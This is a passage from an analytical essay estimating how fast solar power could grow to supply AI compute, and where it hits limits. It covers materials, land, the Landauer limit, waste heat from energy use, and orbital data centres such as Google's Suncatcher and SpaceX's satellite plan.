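| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 | 69 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 6.0 | 480 |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 140 | 540 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 980 | 1,100 |

Caesium and iodine, both ingredients of the perovskite, would run short after about two doublings of present power use. Seawater can supply more iodine, at a higher cost. Caesium is harder to find, but Binder expects that designers could make perovskites without it. Tin and nickel would run short several doublings later. If nobody else needed copper, reserves would last until the system supplied a little over 1,000 terawatts.

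The speed of mining is a more immediate problem than the size of reserves. Growing from 18 to 100 terawatts at one doubling every 16 days would take 40 days and 72 million tonnes of copper. The world's mines produce about 2.5 million tonnes in that time, so they would first have to expand nearly thirtyfold. Using aluminium for many of the cables would reduce the copper needed.

### The case for fossil fuels and nuclear power

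Binder thinks fossil fuels and nuclear power could also achieve payback times of days or weeks with minimal designs. He rejects fossil fuels because their supply is finite and burning them releases carbon dioxide. Fission plants are large and slow to build, and he expects the same of fusion plants, which remain speculative. He considers wind and hydropower too limited in scale.

Fossil fuels could still make sense for the first few doublings. In his calculation using existing technology, they allow the economy to grow at a rate of 1.15 per year, compared with 0.48 using only solar panels. Three doublings would take under two years with fossil fuels and more than four with solar. If fossil fuel use rose in step with the economy, three doublings would release about six years' worth of present emissions. After that, each year of fossil fuel use at the level reached would emit eight times as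 much as the world does now, so the economy would have to switch away from fossil fuels quickly.

Nuclear plants run at night and in any weather, take up little land and can stand next to a data centre, so they need neither large batteries nor long transmission lines. Their slow construction would be a much bigger obstacle to doubling capacity in weeks than to doubling it every year. Suppose a reactor takes five years to build, with an average lag of two and a half years, and then generates as much energy in one month as was used to build it. By the lag equation used earlier, nuclear capacity could at best double about every eight months. If robots cut construction to one year, the doubling time would fall to about three months. Uranium mining, enrichment and the manufacture of reactor vessels would have to grow just as fast.

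### Testing the design

Nobody has built the system, which Binder developed with the help of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7. A later version of the model sized the factories and estimated how long they would take to build. Binder compared ten of the factory designs with their present-day equivalents, and most were between one and six times lighter. When he replaced all of them with factories as heavy as today's, the doubling time rose to 32 days. This is a useful check on the factories, but it doesn't test the panel or the battery.

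If every payback time, breakeven time and lag in the model were ten times too short, the energy supply's doubling time would be ten times as long, or a little over five months. The energy supply would still grow much faster than a fab industry that takes one or two years to double.

The assumed panel efficiency of 25% is at the top of Binder's range of 22–25% for modules, and nobody yet makes perovskites at scale for a system like this. Perovskites also degrade in moisture, heat and light, but a short life would matter little during rapid growth. If panels failed after three months instead of a year, manufacturers would need to make only about 2% more of them to double the stock every 16 days, because nearly all the panels would be less than three months old.

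The battery's catalyst has a similar weakness. Researchers have shown that it works for hundreds of hours, but a year of nightly use would require over 4,000. If it fails, replacing it with simpler catalysts would lower the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%, so the economy would need a few more panels.

Weather is a more serious problem for the design, because its batteries hold only about 12 hours of supply, enough for one night. Storage for three days would raise the embodied energy from 0.90 to about 1.8 megajoules per watt and double the payback time to 20 days, not counting the extra panels needed to charge the batteries. Data centres could instead slow down in bad weather or use power from elsewhere, but aluminium smelters cannot stop for long without damage. Wind and hail could also tear such a light film, and weeds could grow through it.

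The system would soon need a great deal of land. Allowing for losses in the batteries and on the line, supplying 100 terawatts would take about 3.8 million square kilometres, an area larger than India. Adding 18 terawatts, which is what the world now uses, in 16 days would mean covering an area the size of Switzerland every day. In all of 2025, panel makers worldwide produced enough panels to cover about 3,000 square kilometres.

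Short-lived panels become a burden once growth stops, since the whole stock then needs replacing every year. Making the replacements would take only about 3% of the system's energy output, but the material demands are much greater. A 100-terawatt system would discard about 380 million tonnes of film and staples a year, roughly equal to the world's current plastics output, and the discarded panels would contain toxic lead. It would also need 9 million tonnes of iodine a year, more than all known reserves, unless recyclers recovered nearly all of it from the film. According to Fraunhofer ISE, recyclers now recover only the glass, frame and junction box of a solar panel because the rest isn't worth the cost. A mature economy would do better to switch to panels that last for decades.

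### How fast solar power has grown

Yearly solar installations rose from 17 gigawatts in 2010 to 698 in 2025, doubling every 2.8 years on average, according to IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026). They grew by 93% in 2023, the fastest recent rate, then by 28% in 2024 and 16% in 2025. Total installed capacity reached 2,973 gigawatts in 2025, 31% more than a year earlier. At that rate it would double in 2.6 years.

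SolarPower Europe, an industry association, counts 664 gigawatts of new solar capacity in 2025, up 12%. The gap between counts is mostly due to China, where official figures don't always show how a solar farm's capacity was measured. By the association's count, the world's total solar capacity passed 3 terawatts in 2026, less than two years after reaching 2 (pv magazine, *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025*, 2026). It forecasts 612 gigawatts of new capacity for 2026, or 724 in its high scenario (TaiyangNews, *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead*). The lower figure would be the first annual decline in two decades (PVTIME, *Global PV Additions Set for First Two-Decade Fall in 2026*).

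The slowdown comes from permits, grid connections and low electricity prices at sunny hours, not from a shortage of panels. IEA PVPS finds that factories could supply a market of about a terawatt a year, and that panel prices in China have fallen by more than 60% since early 2023. Past growth therefore reflects demand and grids more than how fast factories could make panels if every panel had a buyer.

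Binder's design is far beyond what ordinary progress would deliver. Fraunhofer ISE reports that energy payback times for silicon systems have fallen by 12.8% with each doubling of cumulative production. Getting from one year to 10.4 days at that rate would take 26 more doublings, or tens of millions of times as many panels as manufacturers have ever made. The gain would have to come from a different product, which someone would have to develop before the rapid doubling could begin.

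The solar panels installed in 2025 will supply roughly four times as much power as a year's production of AI chips now draws. PVTIME reports that solar panels generated 2,778 TWh that year, which implies that they deliver about 12% of their rated capacity on average. At that rate, the 698 gigawatts installed in 2025 will supply an average of about 85 gigawatts. If chip output doubled every year while solar installations stayed level, new chips would need all the new solar power in about two years.

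## How much compute Earth's sunlight could power

Solar panels now generate an average of about 0.3 terawatts, while the sunlight that reaches Earth carries about 174,000 terawatts. The amount of compute this sunlight could power depends on how much land the panels cover, how much of the light they turn into electricity, and how many operations chips perform per joule.

### From sunlight to electricity

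Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun. Earth intercepts a disc of light with the planet's own radius R, 6,371 kilometres:

1,361 × πR² ≈ 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts

Earth intercepts 174 petawatts (PW) of sunlight, or 174,000 terawatts. Clouds, air and the surface reflect about 30% of it, and the planet absorbs the other 122 PW. About 94 PW reaches the surface. Land covers 29% of the surface and receives about 27 PW.

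Binder's thin-film panel yields an average of 40 watts per square metre at a site that receives 200. He puts the limit for all land at about 6 PW, which matches this yield multiplied by the land area of 149 million square kilometres:

40 × 1.49 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁵ watts

The figure is somewhat high, because sunlight averages closer to 185 watts per square metre over all land, which would give 5.5 PW. Losses in batteries and long transmission lines have a larger effect. The earlier figure of 3.8 million square kilometres per 100 terawatts includes these losses, and at that rate all land would deliver only about 4 PW. Data centres next to the panels could avoid the losses by running only in daylight, but they would need about five times as many chips to use all the power, because the midday peak is about five times the average.

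The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at over 600 exajoules, an average of about 19 terawatts. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips that major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. The estimate includes servers, networks and cooling, and assumes every chip runs at full load. The table compares both figures with the output of solar panels at 40 watts per square metre, before storage and transmission losses.

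| Area covered | Million km² | Average power (PW) | Multiple of world energy use | Multiple of AI's 30 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of land | 1.5 | 0.06 | 3 | 2,000 |
| 10% of land | 15 | 0.6 | 31 | 20,000 |
| Deserts and other barren land | 28 | 1.1 | 59 | 37,000 |
| 10% of the ocean | 36 | 1.4 | 76 | 48,000 |
| All land | 149 | 6.0 | 310 | 200,000 |

One per cent of Earth's land is slightly less than the area of Mongolia. Floating panels could add 14 PW if they covered the whole ocean, but today they are mostly on lakes and reservoirs. At sea they would have to withstand storms and salt, and they would shade the plankton that fish depend on.

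### From watts to operations and brains

Nvidia rates its GB200 accelerator at about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second at 1,200 watts, or 4.2 × 10¹² operations per joule. Epoch AI estimates that the other parts of the server multiply the accelerator's power use by 1.53, that networking and other computing equipment multiply the result by 1.14, and that cooling and electrical losses multiply it again by 1.4. The whole data centre therefore uses 2.44 times the accelerator's power and performs about 1.7 × 10¹² operations per joule.

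Existing chips are slightly less efficient on average. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that chips with the computing power of over 15 million H100s draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the equipment around them. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second, so these chips average about 3 × 10¹² operations per joule, or 1.2 × 10¹² with overheads.

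These are rated speeds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that real performance can fall short of them, and many programs run at less than half the rated speed. If programs reach 40% of rated speed and some power is lost in batteries and long transmission lines, panels on 1% of land would support about 3 × 10²⁵ operations per second. At full rated speed and without those losses, panels on all land would support about 10²⁸. Most of this 400-fold range comes from the difference in land area.

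To express these numbers in human brains, we need an estimate of how much computation a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The method he gives most weight estimates the compute needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities, and it suggests that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second would be enough. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software.

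| Land covered | Operations per second | Brains at 10¹⁷ each | Brains at 10¹⁵ each | Brains at 10¹³ each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10²⁶ | 1 billion | 100 billion | 10 trillion |
| 10% | 10²⁷ | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 100 trillion |
| All | 10²⁸ | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 1,000 trillion |

At Carlsmith's central estimate of the compute needed to match a human brain, solar panels covering all land could power more than a thousand brain-equivalents for each living person. Each brain-equivalent would draw about 590 watts, which is more than the 400 watts given earlier for a server because it includes networking and cooling.

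The range in the table doesn't cover all of Carlsmith's uncertainty. He thinks there is a less than 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ operations per second. If it took 10²¹, all land would support only 10 million brain-equivalents. He asks readers not to rely heavily on his numbers, and notes that a computer also needs enough memory and fast enough connections to do what a brain does. The operations he counts may also need more than the 8 bits assumed here.

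### The Landauer limit

Better chips would get more operations from the same sunlight. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer identified a minimum energy for erasing information, which limits how efficient ordinary computing can become.

A stored bit may be 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasure therefore lowers the bit's entropy from k ln 2 to k ln 1, which is zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, which gives

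Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

*Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (2026) cites experiments from 2012 and 2014 that tested this limit. Both teams stored a bit in the position of a microscopic bead and measured the energy needed to erase it. The slower they erased it, the closer the average energy came to kT ln 2.

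Cooling the chip lowers T but doesn't reduce the minimum total energy. Even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy moving heat from the cold chip to its warm surroundings to bring the total back to the room-temperature limit.

Carlsmith also uses the limit to put an upper bound on the brain's computation. A brain uses about 20 watts, so at body temperature it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than this. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, but he thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more computation than this kind of bound allows.

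### Why chips use so much more

*RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for designing low-energy circuits, puts the switching energy of ordinary chips at about a million times the Landauer limit. Some of the extra energy is needed for reliability. The chance that thermal noise flips a switch is roughly exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy holding the switch in place. In a chip with 10¹¹ transistors, each switching a billion times a second, there are about 3 × 10²⁷ switching events a year. To keep errors to no more than about one a year, E has to be about 63 kT, or 90 times the Landauer limit.

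Wires account for much of the rest. By the formula given earlier, charging and discharging a wire uses C × V² of energy. On-chip wire has a capacitance of roughly 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre, so at 0.7 volts a wire only 30 micrometres long uses a million times the limit, and a one-millimetre wire uses over 30 million times the limit. Engineers can shorten wires by stacking circuits or placing memory closer to the processor, but cannot eliminate them.

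Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much more energy-efficient chips could become. Citing a study by Epoch AI, Forethought allows for about 200 times more operations per joule within the current approach to chipmaking, which it rounds down to 100. To estimate the physical limit, Forethought reasons that an operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases at least 8 bits, or about 10 with intermediate steps. At the limit, one joule is enough to erase 3 × 10²⁰ bits, and therefore to perform 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Forethought puts current chips at 10¹³ operations per joule, so efficiency could rise roughly three-million-fold.

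Ten erasures per operation seems too few for ordinary circuits. Multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers by the usual method takes 64 single-bit multiplications before any adding. If each erased about one bit, the maximum gain would be at least six times smaller. Forethought's starting point is also high for 8-bit arithmetic. The GB200 reaches less than half of it, which leaves more room for improvement and partly cancels the first correction. A million-fold gain therefore remains a fair rough figure for the limit, though nobody knows how to build chips that come close to it.

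| Efficiency of the chips | Operations per joule | Operations per second, 1% of land | Operations per second, all land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's, with overheads | 1.7 × 10¹² | 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ |
| 200 times better | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| A million times better | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 10³² | 10³⁴ |

If chips became 200 times more energy-efficient, solar panels on 1% of Earth's land could power twice as much compute as panels on all of it could with today's chips.

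### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. A reversible gate preserves enough information to recover its inputs. One such gate takes two bits, leaves the first unchanged, and flips the second if the first is 1. Applying it twice restores both bits.

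A long reversible calculation would fill its memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would release the heat that reversible computing is meant to avoid. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can instead copy the answer into blank memory and then run the calculation backwards, which clears the intermediate results without erasing them. In principle the heat can then fall below kT ln 2 per operation, although running backwards takes time and the circuit needs extra memory.

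Reversible logic can save energy even in chips that operate far above the Landauer limit. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) explains that a reversible circuit can return most of the switching energy to a special power supply that reuses it. About a dozen research programmes have made such test chips from ordinary transistors. But *RENESIS* points out that if such a circuit erases a bit, it loses the full switching energy and not just kT ln 2.

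Recovering the energy requires charging each wire slowly. If R is the wire's resistance and the circuit takes a time t, much longer than RC, to charge it, then

heat ≈ (RC/t) × C × V²

Performing each operation ten times more slowly cuts its heat to a tenth, but the chip also performs a tenth as many operations per second, so it draws a hundredth of the power. With a fixed power supply, an economy could run a hundred times as many of these chips and get ten times as much compute. The method is therefore useful when fabs are plentiful and spare energy is scarce.

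Making so many chips would use up some of the gain. A 700-watt accelerator slowed in this way would draw 7 watts. Making one takes 320 kWh, by the earlier count that includes memory and the board. Over a five-year life, that averages 7.3 watts, slightly more than the chip would use. Longer-lasting chips would lower this average. Transistors also leak current all the time, so below a certain speed, slowing them further stops saving energy.

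Superconducting circuits lose much less energy. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an 8-bit adder from 2019 that released 24 kT of heat per junction, the circuit's basic switching element. At the adder's operating temperature of about 4 kelvin, that is half the room-temperature limit for erasing a bit. But a refrigerator uses several hundred watts to remove one watt of heat at that temperature, which brings the total energy to more than a hundred times the limit.

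### How many doublings remain

If AI's power use grew from 30 gigawatts to 6 PW, it would rise 200,000-fold:

log₂(200,000) ≈ 17.6 doublings

Panels on 1% of land would allow 11 doublings, and panels on 10% would allow 14.3. If growth is fast, this tenfold difference in area makes only a small difference in how long growth can continue.

| Land covered | Doublings | Time at one per 3 years | Time at one per year | Time at one per month |
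|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.0 | 33 years | 11 years | 11 months |
| 10% | 14.3 | 43 years | 14 years | 14 months |
| All | 17.6 | 53 years | 18 years | 18 months |

Recent growth falls between the first two rates. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, a doubling time of 1.7 years. At that rate, AI would reach 6 PW in 30 years. The research firm Gartner expects electricity use by AI servers to rise from 95 TWh in 2025 to 175 TWh in 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Global data centre electricity consumption to reach 565TWh in 2026, says Gartner*. That would be a doubling time of 1.1 years.

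The IEA expects slower growth over the rest of the decade. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, data centres of all kinds now have 120 gigawatts of capacity, and the agency expects them to add another 120 by 2030, three-quarters of it for AI. AI capacity would then grow from about 30 gigawatts to 120, doubling twice in about five years. At that pace, it would reach 6 PW 44 years from now.

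The growth in the one-month column is far faster than in any fab forecast described so far, and it would mean covering half of all land in the final month. If fab capacity doubled every one to two years, as the earlier estimates for an automated industry suggest, and AI's power use grew at the same rate, reaching 6 PW would take 18 to 35 years.

Wafer output would have to grow less than AI's power use, because AI chips take only part of today's leading-edge wafers and fabs would have several years to build up the stock of chips. The former ASML engineer's figures imply 25–30 million leading-edge wafers per terawatt of chips and servers. At the 6 PW ceiling, if networking and cooling use some of the power and chips last five years, fabs would have to make about 20 billion wafers a year. That is roughly 5,000 times TSMC's present leading-edge output, or a little over 12 doublings.

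Better efficiency would let compute keep growing after power stopped growing. A 200-fold gain adds 7.6 doublings of compute, and a million-fold gain adds about 20. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) suggest in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that better software might also make each operation about a trillion times more useful. They stress that this estimate is very uncertain. It relies partly on a guess at how much computation a future model would need for training, compared with a human brain's lifetime of learning.

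### Land and power for everything else

The 6 PW figure assumes that solar panels cover all of Earth's land. Farms and pastures now take up about 48 million square kilometres, almost a third of all land, and forests about 40 million. Ice covers another 15 million, mostly in Antarctica, where panels would get no sun for months each year. Covering farmland would require people to eat much less meat or grow food indoors, which takes a lot of electricity. Covering forests would destroy the habitat of most land species.

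Deserts and other barren land alone would supply 1.1 PW, 2.4 doublings short of the full 6 PW. The sunniest deserts receive 250 watts per square metre or more, so their yield could be higher. But people and wildlife live in deserts, and states would have to agree on who may use the land and the power.

People would also want energy for themselves. An average American uses about 9 kilowatts, including fuel. If all 8.2 billion people used that much, they would need about 75 terawatts. That is more than panels on 1% of land could supply, but only about 1% of the 6 petawatts. Factories, mines and robots would also need power, especially while industry was expanding.

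Forethought allows for this by assuming that AI's share of the world's electricity rises from an estimated 0.1–0.3% in early 2025 to 10–30%. But it also assumes that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy capture 3,000-fold. If the baseline is today's total energy use, that would be 57 PW, twice the sunlight that falls on land. If the baseline is electricity alone, which now averages about 3.6 TW, it would be 11 PW, still nearly twice Binder's figure.

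Forethought's final estimate for AI is lower, at 300,000 times AI's power use in early 2025. That comes to between 1 and 3 PW, based on Forethought's figures for AI's share of electricity. If AI received 10–30% of Binder's 6 PW, it would have 0.6 to 1.8 PW, which is 14.3 to 15.9 doublings from 30 gigawatts. AI would therefore reach its ceiling only two or three doublings sooner if most of the electricity went to other uses.

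## Heat rejection on Earth and in orbit

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, which has to leave the chips, then the building, and eventually the planet. Pumps and fans can move heat out of the chips and the building, but it can leave Earth only as radiation.

An H100 gives off up to 700 watts of heat from about 8 cm² of silicon, or 86 watts per square centimetre. That is more than 800 times the intensity of bright midday sunshine. Szondy (2026) writes in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* that air cooling no longer suffices for AI chips. Builders instead pump liquid through metal plates pressed against the processors.

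Many sites then shed the heat by evaporating water, which carries away about 2.4 megajoules per kilogram. Cooling one gigawatt entirely this way takes about 13 million cubic metres of water a year. Cooling 6 petawatts (PW), the earlier estimate for solar panels on all land, would evaporate water at about twice the combined flow of the world's rivers. Dry cooling uses fans instead of water, blowing outside air past pipes that carry the hot liquid. Cooling one gigawatt with air that warms by 15 degrees takes about 55,000 cubic metres of air a second. The fans use extra electricity, and dry cooling is easier when chips tolerate warm coolant. A water shortage can therefore rule out a site, but it doesn't limit compute worldwide.

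### How much added heat would warm the planet

Earth's surface measures 510 million square kilometres, so 6 PW of new heat comes to

6 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (5.1 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 12 watts per square metre

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air changes the planet's energy balance by about 3.9 watts per square metre, so this would be three times as much.

The sunlight that Earth absorbs averages 240 watts per square metre of its surface. To keep a steady temperature, the planet must radiate the same amount. A perfect radiator at temperature T gives off σT⁴ per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, so Earth radiates like a body at 255 kelvin. Warming it by one degree increases the radiation by

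4σT³ ≈ 3.8 watts per square metre

By this formula, 12 watts per square metre would warm the planet by about 3 degrees.

The real climate would warm more, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and sea. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 3 degrees of warming, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4, so each degree takes about 1.3 watts of added heat per square metre. At that rate, 6 PW of new heat would warm Earth by about 9 degrees. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of 25 degrees, for fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, must leave out most of these feedbacks. The oceans would delay much of the warming by decades, so a fast-growing industry could build its power plants well before their full effect on the climate appeared.

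Human energy use now adds only about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface, but the figure is higher in rich countries. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux* gives 0.39 watts per square metre for the continental United States and 0.68 for western Europe, up to 40% of the local warming effect of carbon dioxide.

### Published estimates of the limit

In 2008, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson calculated that waste heat would warm Earth within 250 years even if greenhouse gases stopped rising, according to *It's Not Just Greenhouse Gases, But Waste Heat as Well* (Venkataraman, 2009). *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) cites his estimate of about 10 degrees of warming in 350 years. That much warming would fit energy use growing by 1.7–2% a year.

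Balbi and Lingam assume growth of about 1% a year and find that a planet like Earth would become uninhabitable in less than 1,000 years. They use warming of 6, 12 and 42 degrees as thresholds of increasing harm. The table applies the rule of 1.3 watts per degree to these thresholds, starting from today's 19 terawatts and counting all energy as new heat.

| Warming (degrees) | Added heat (W/m²) | Power (PW) | Time at 1% growth a year | Time at one doubling a year |
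|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 360 years | 5.1 years |
| 6 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 540 years | 7.7 years |
| 12 | 16 | 8.0 | 610 years | 8.7 years |
| 42 | 55 | 28 | 730 years | 10.5 years |

The last row is very rough because feedbacks would not stay constant over such a large change. Still, a problem that would take centuries to develop at ordinary growth rates would develop in about a decade during an industrial explosion.

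Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, sets a lower ceiling of about 1 PW, which he calls the hypsithermal limit. He notes speculation among climatologists that 2 PW might melt the polar ice caps. He wanted to find how many microscopic robots the planet could support, and arrived at about 10 kilograms of active machinery per person. He later applied a heat limit to runaway self-replicating robots in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000).

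Freitas's figure of 1 PW is reasonable, although he did not derive it from a climate model. It is equivalent to 2 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, which would cause about 1.5 degrees of warming beyond that caused by greenhouse gases. Starting from 30 gigawatts, AI's power use would reach 1 PW after 15 doublings and the full 6 PW after 17.6.

### Which energy sources add heat

These estimates apply to energy that would not otherwise have warmed Earth. Fission and fusion release energy stored in atomic nuclei, and power beamed down from orbit brings in sunlight that would mostly have missed the planet. But solar panels on the ground use light that was already arriving, most of which the land would have turned into heat anyway. The panels turn some of it into electricity, which later becomes heat in a data centre.

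Balbi and Lingam's equations therefore count only the change in reflectivity, the share of light that a surface sends back:

net heat = sunlight × (reflectivity of the land − reflectivity of the panels)

Suppose panels cover all land and make it darker by 0.2. With sunlight of 200 watts per square metre, the net heat is

200 × 1.49 × 10¹⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁵ watts

This again comes to about 12 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, the same as 6 PW of heat from a new source. The two figures match because Binder's panels also deliver 20% of the sunlight as electricity, so each watt they deliver adds one watt of heat. The true figure is somewhat lower, since clouds and air would have kept some of the reflected light from escaping.

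A fission plant does worse, because it turns only about a third of its heat into electricity and so adds about three watts of heat for every watt it delivers. The table assumes that users on the ground receive 80% of the beamed power that reaches Earth from orbit, and that the rest becomes heat.

| Source | Heat added per watt of electricity (W) | Heat from 6 PW of electricity (W/m²) | Warming (degrees) |
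|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 3 | 35 | 27 |
| Solar, land darkened by 0.3 | 1.5 | 18 | 14 |
| Power beamed from orbit | 1.25 | 15 | 11 |
| Solar, land darkened by 0.2 | 1 | 12 | 9 |
| Solar, land darkened by 0.1 | 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Solar, reflectivity unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Solar panels on the ground can therefore warm Earth. Bright sand reflects 30–40% of sunlight, so dark panels in a desert could add more heat per watt than power from orbit. Panels would add little heat in forests, which are already dark, but clearing the trees would release carbon dioxide. If panels covered all deserts and other barren land and lowered the fraction of sunlight it reflects by 0.3, they would warm Earth by about 2.5 degrees. If they covered 1% of land and lowered that fraction by 0.2, the warming would be less than a tenth of a degree.

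### Reflecting more sunlight elsewhere

Panel makers could avoid much of this heat by making panels reflect the light they can't use. About a quarter of the energy in sunlight is infrared light with wavelengths longer than 1,000 nanometres, which perovskite panels like Binder's would hardly convert to electricity. A panel that reflected all of this infrared light would have about the same overall reflectivity as average land. Existing panels absorb most of this light, and a reflective layer would add some mass and embodied energy to a very thin film.

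Builders could also brighten other surfaces to offset the darkening from panels. If white material raised a surface's reflectivity by 0.4, each square kilometre of it could offset two square kilometres of panels that lower the land's reflectivity by 0.2. Offsetting panels on 10% of land would then require about 7.5 million square kilometres of bright surface, nearly the area of Australia, and more in cloudy places. If panels covered all land, builders could brighten only the ocean.

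Freitas rejects giant sunshades in orbit because he expects them to devastate photosynthesis without much reducing the heat at the surface. His objection seems too strong for moderate amounts of heat. Blocking 5% of sunlight would offset 12 watts per square metre on average, though it would also cut the output of solar panels by 5% and change rainfall. Removing all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air would offset a little over 1 PW of heat. According to Freitas, even removing every greenhouse gas would raise his limit by a factor of at most 10 to 20 and would destroy the present ecology.

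### Radiators in orbit

A satellite has no air or water around it, so it sheds all its heat by radiation. A flat radiator gives off heat from both faces. Real surfaces radiate about 90% as well as a perfect radiator, so at 330 kelvin, or 57°C,

2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 330⁴ ≈ 1,200 watts per square metre

A terawatt of chips would need about 830 square kilometres of radiators. A radiator's output rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so running the radiators at 360 kelvin would reduce the area by 30%, but the hotter chips would leak more current and wear out sooner.

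The solar panels would be larger than the radiators. Above the atmosphere, panels of ordinary efficiency deliver about 270 watts per square metre, so a terawatt takes 3,700 square kilometres of them. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes combining solar cells, chips and radiator in one panel to save mass. The heat balance allows this, because a panel that faces the Sun and absorbs 90% of the light takes in 1,225 watts per square metre, which it can radiate from both faces at about 58°C. Chips spread evenly across the panel wouldn't raise this temperature, since their heat comes from light the panel has already absorbed.

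Moving computing to low orbit would not fully avoid Earth's heat limit. At an altitude of 650 kilometres, a solar panel edge-on to Earth sends about a quarter of its heat towards the planet. The panel absorbs about 4.5 watts of sunlight for each watt of electricity, so Earth receives roughly one watt of heat per watt of computing. This is about as much as from solar panels on the ground that lower the land's reflectivity by 0.2. The heat would matter little for a few terawatts of computing, but moving petawatts to low orbit would bring little relief. At geostationary altitude, about 36,000 kilometres, less than 1% of the heat would reach Earth.

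### Google's Suncatcher study

Google's Project Suncatcher would put its AI chips, called TPUs, on satellites that stay in almost constant sunlight by following the line between day and night. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometre. Neighbouring satellites would fly 100–200 metres apart, so lasers could carry far more data between them than today's satellite links do. A laboratory test reached 800 gigabits a second each way, but each link would need about 10 terabits a second.

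They also exposed a TPU to a proton beam. Its memory began to malfunction at almost three times the radiation dose expected in five years, and the chip suffered no permanent failure at 20 times the five-year dose. If a chip gave one answer a second, radiation would silently corrupt about one answer in three million. They consider that rate acceptable for running models, but leave its effect on training for further study.

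They find that the price of SpaceX launches has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass launched. If that continued, launch would cost less than $200 per kilogram by about 2035, after SpaceX had launched another 370,000 tonnes. Launching that much would take about 180 flights a year of Starship, SpaceX's new reusable rocket, each carrying 200 tonnes.

At that price, launching a satellite like the latest Starlinks would cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year of its life. Launching other types of satellite would cost up to $7,500. American data centres spend $570–3,000 per kilowatt-year on electricity. At the current launch price of $3,600 per kilogram, launching even the Starlink type would cost $14,700.

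In some ways, the comparison is too favorable to orbit. It compares launch costs with the power bill but leaves out the cost of building the satellites. The Starlink mass, 20.5 kilograms per kilowatt, comes from communications satellites that do not carry a full load of AI chips and the radiators to cool them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave cooling, repair and fast links to the ground for later work. In October 2026, Google launched an experimental satellite for the project on a SpaceX rocket, according to UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

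### SpaceX's million satellites

In January 2026 SpaceX applied to the FCC, the American regulator that licenses satellites, to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. SpaceX called them a first step towards a civilisation "that can harness the Sun's full power", according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC approved the plan on 25 November. SpaceX calls the system Starmind and hopes to launch the first satellites in the third quarter of 2027, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX отримала дозвіл на запуск мільйона супутників для космічних дата-центрів* (2026).

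Each satellite would run an average of 175 kilowatts of computing, and up to 250, according to Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*. The full million would together average 175 gigawatts, about three times the electricity that all data centres used in 2025. The licence requires SpaceX to have 10% of the satellites in orbit by 2035 and all by 2040.

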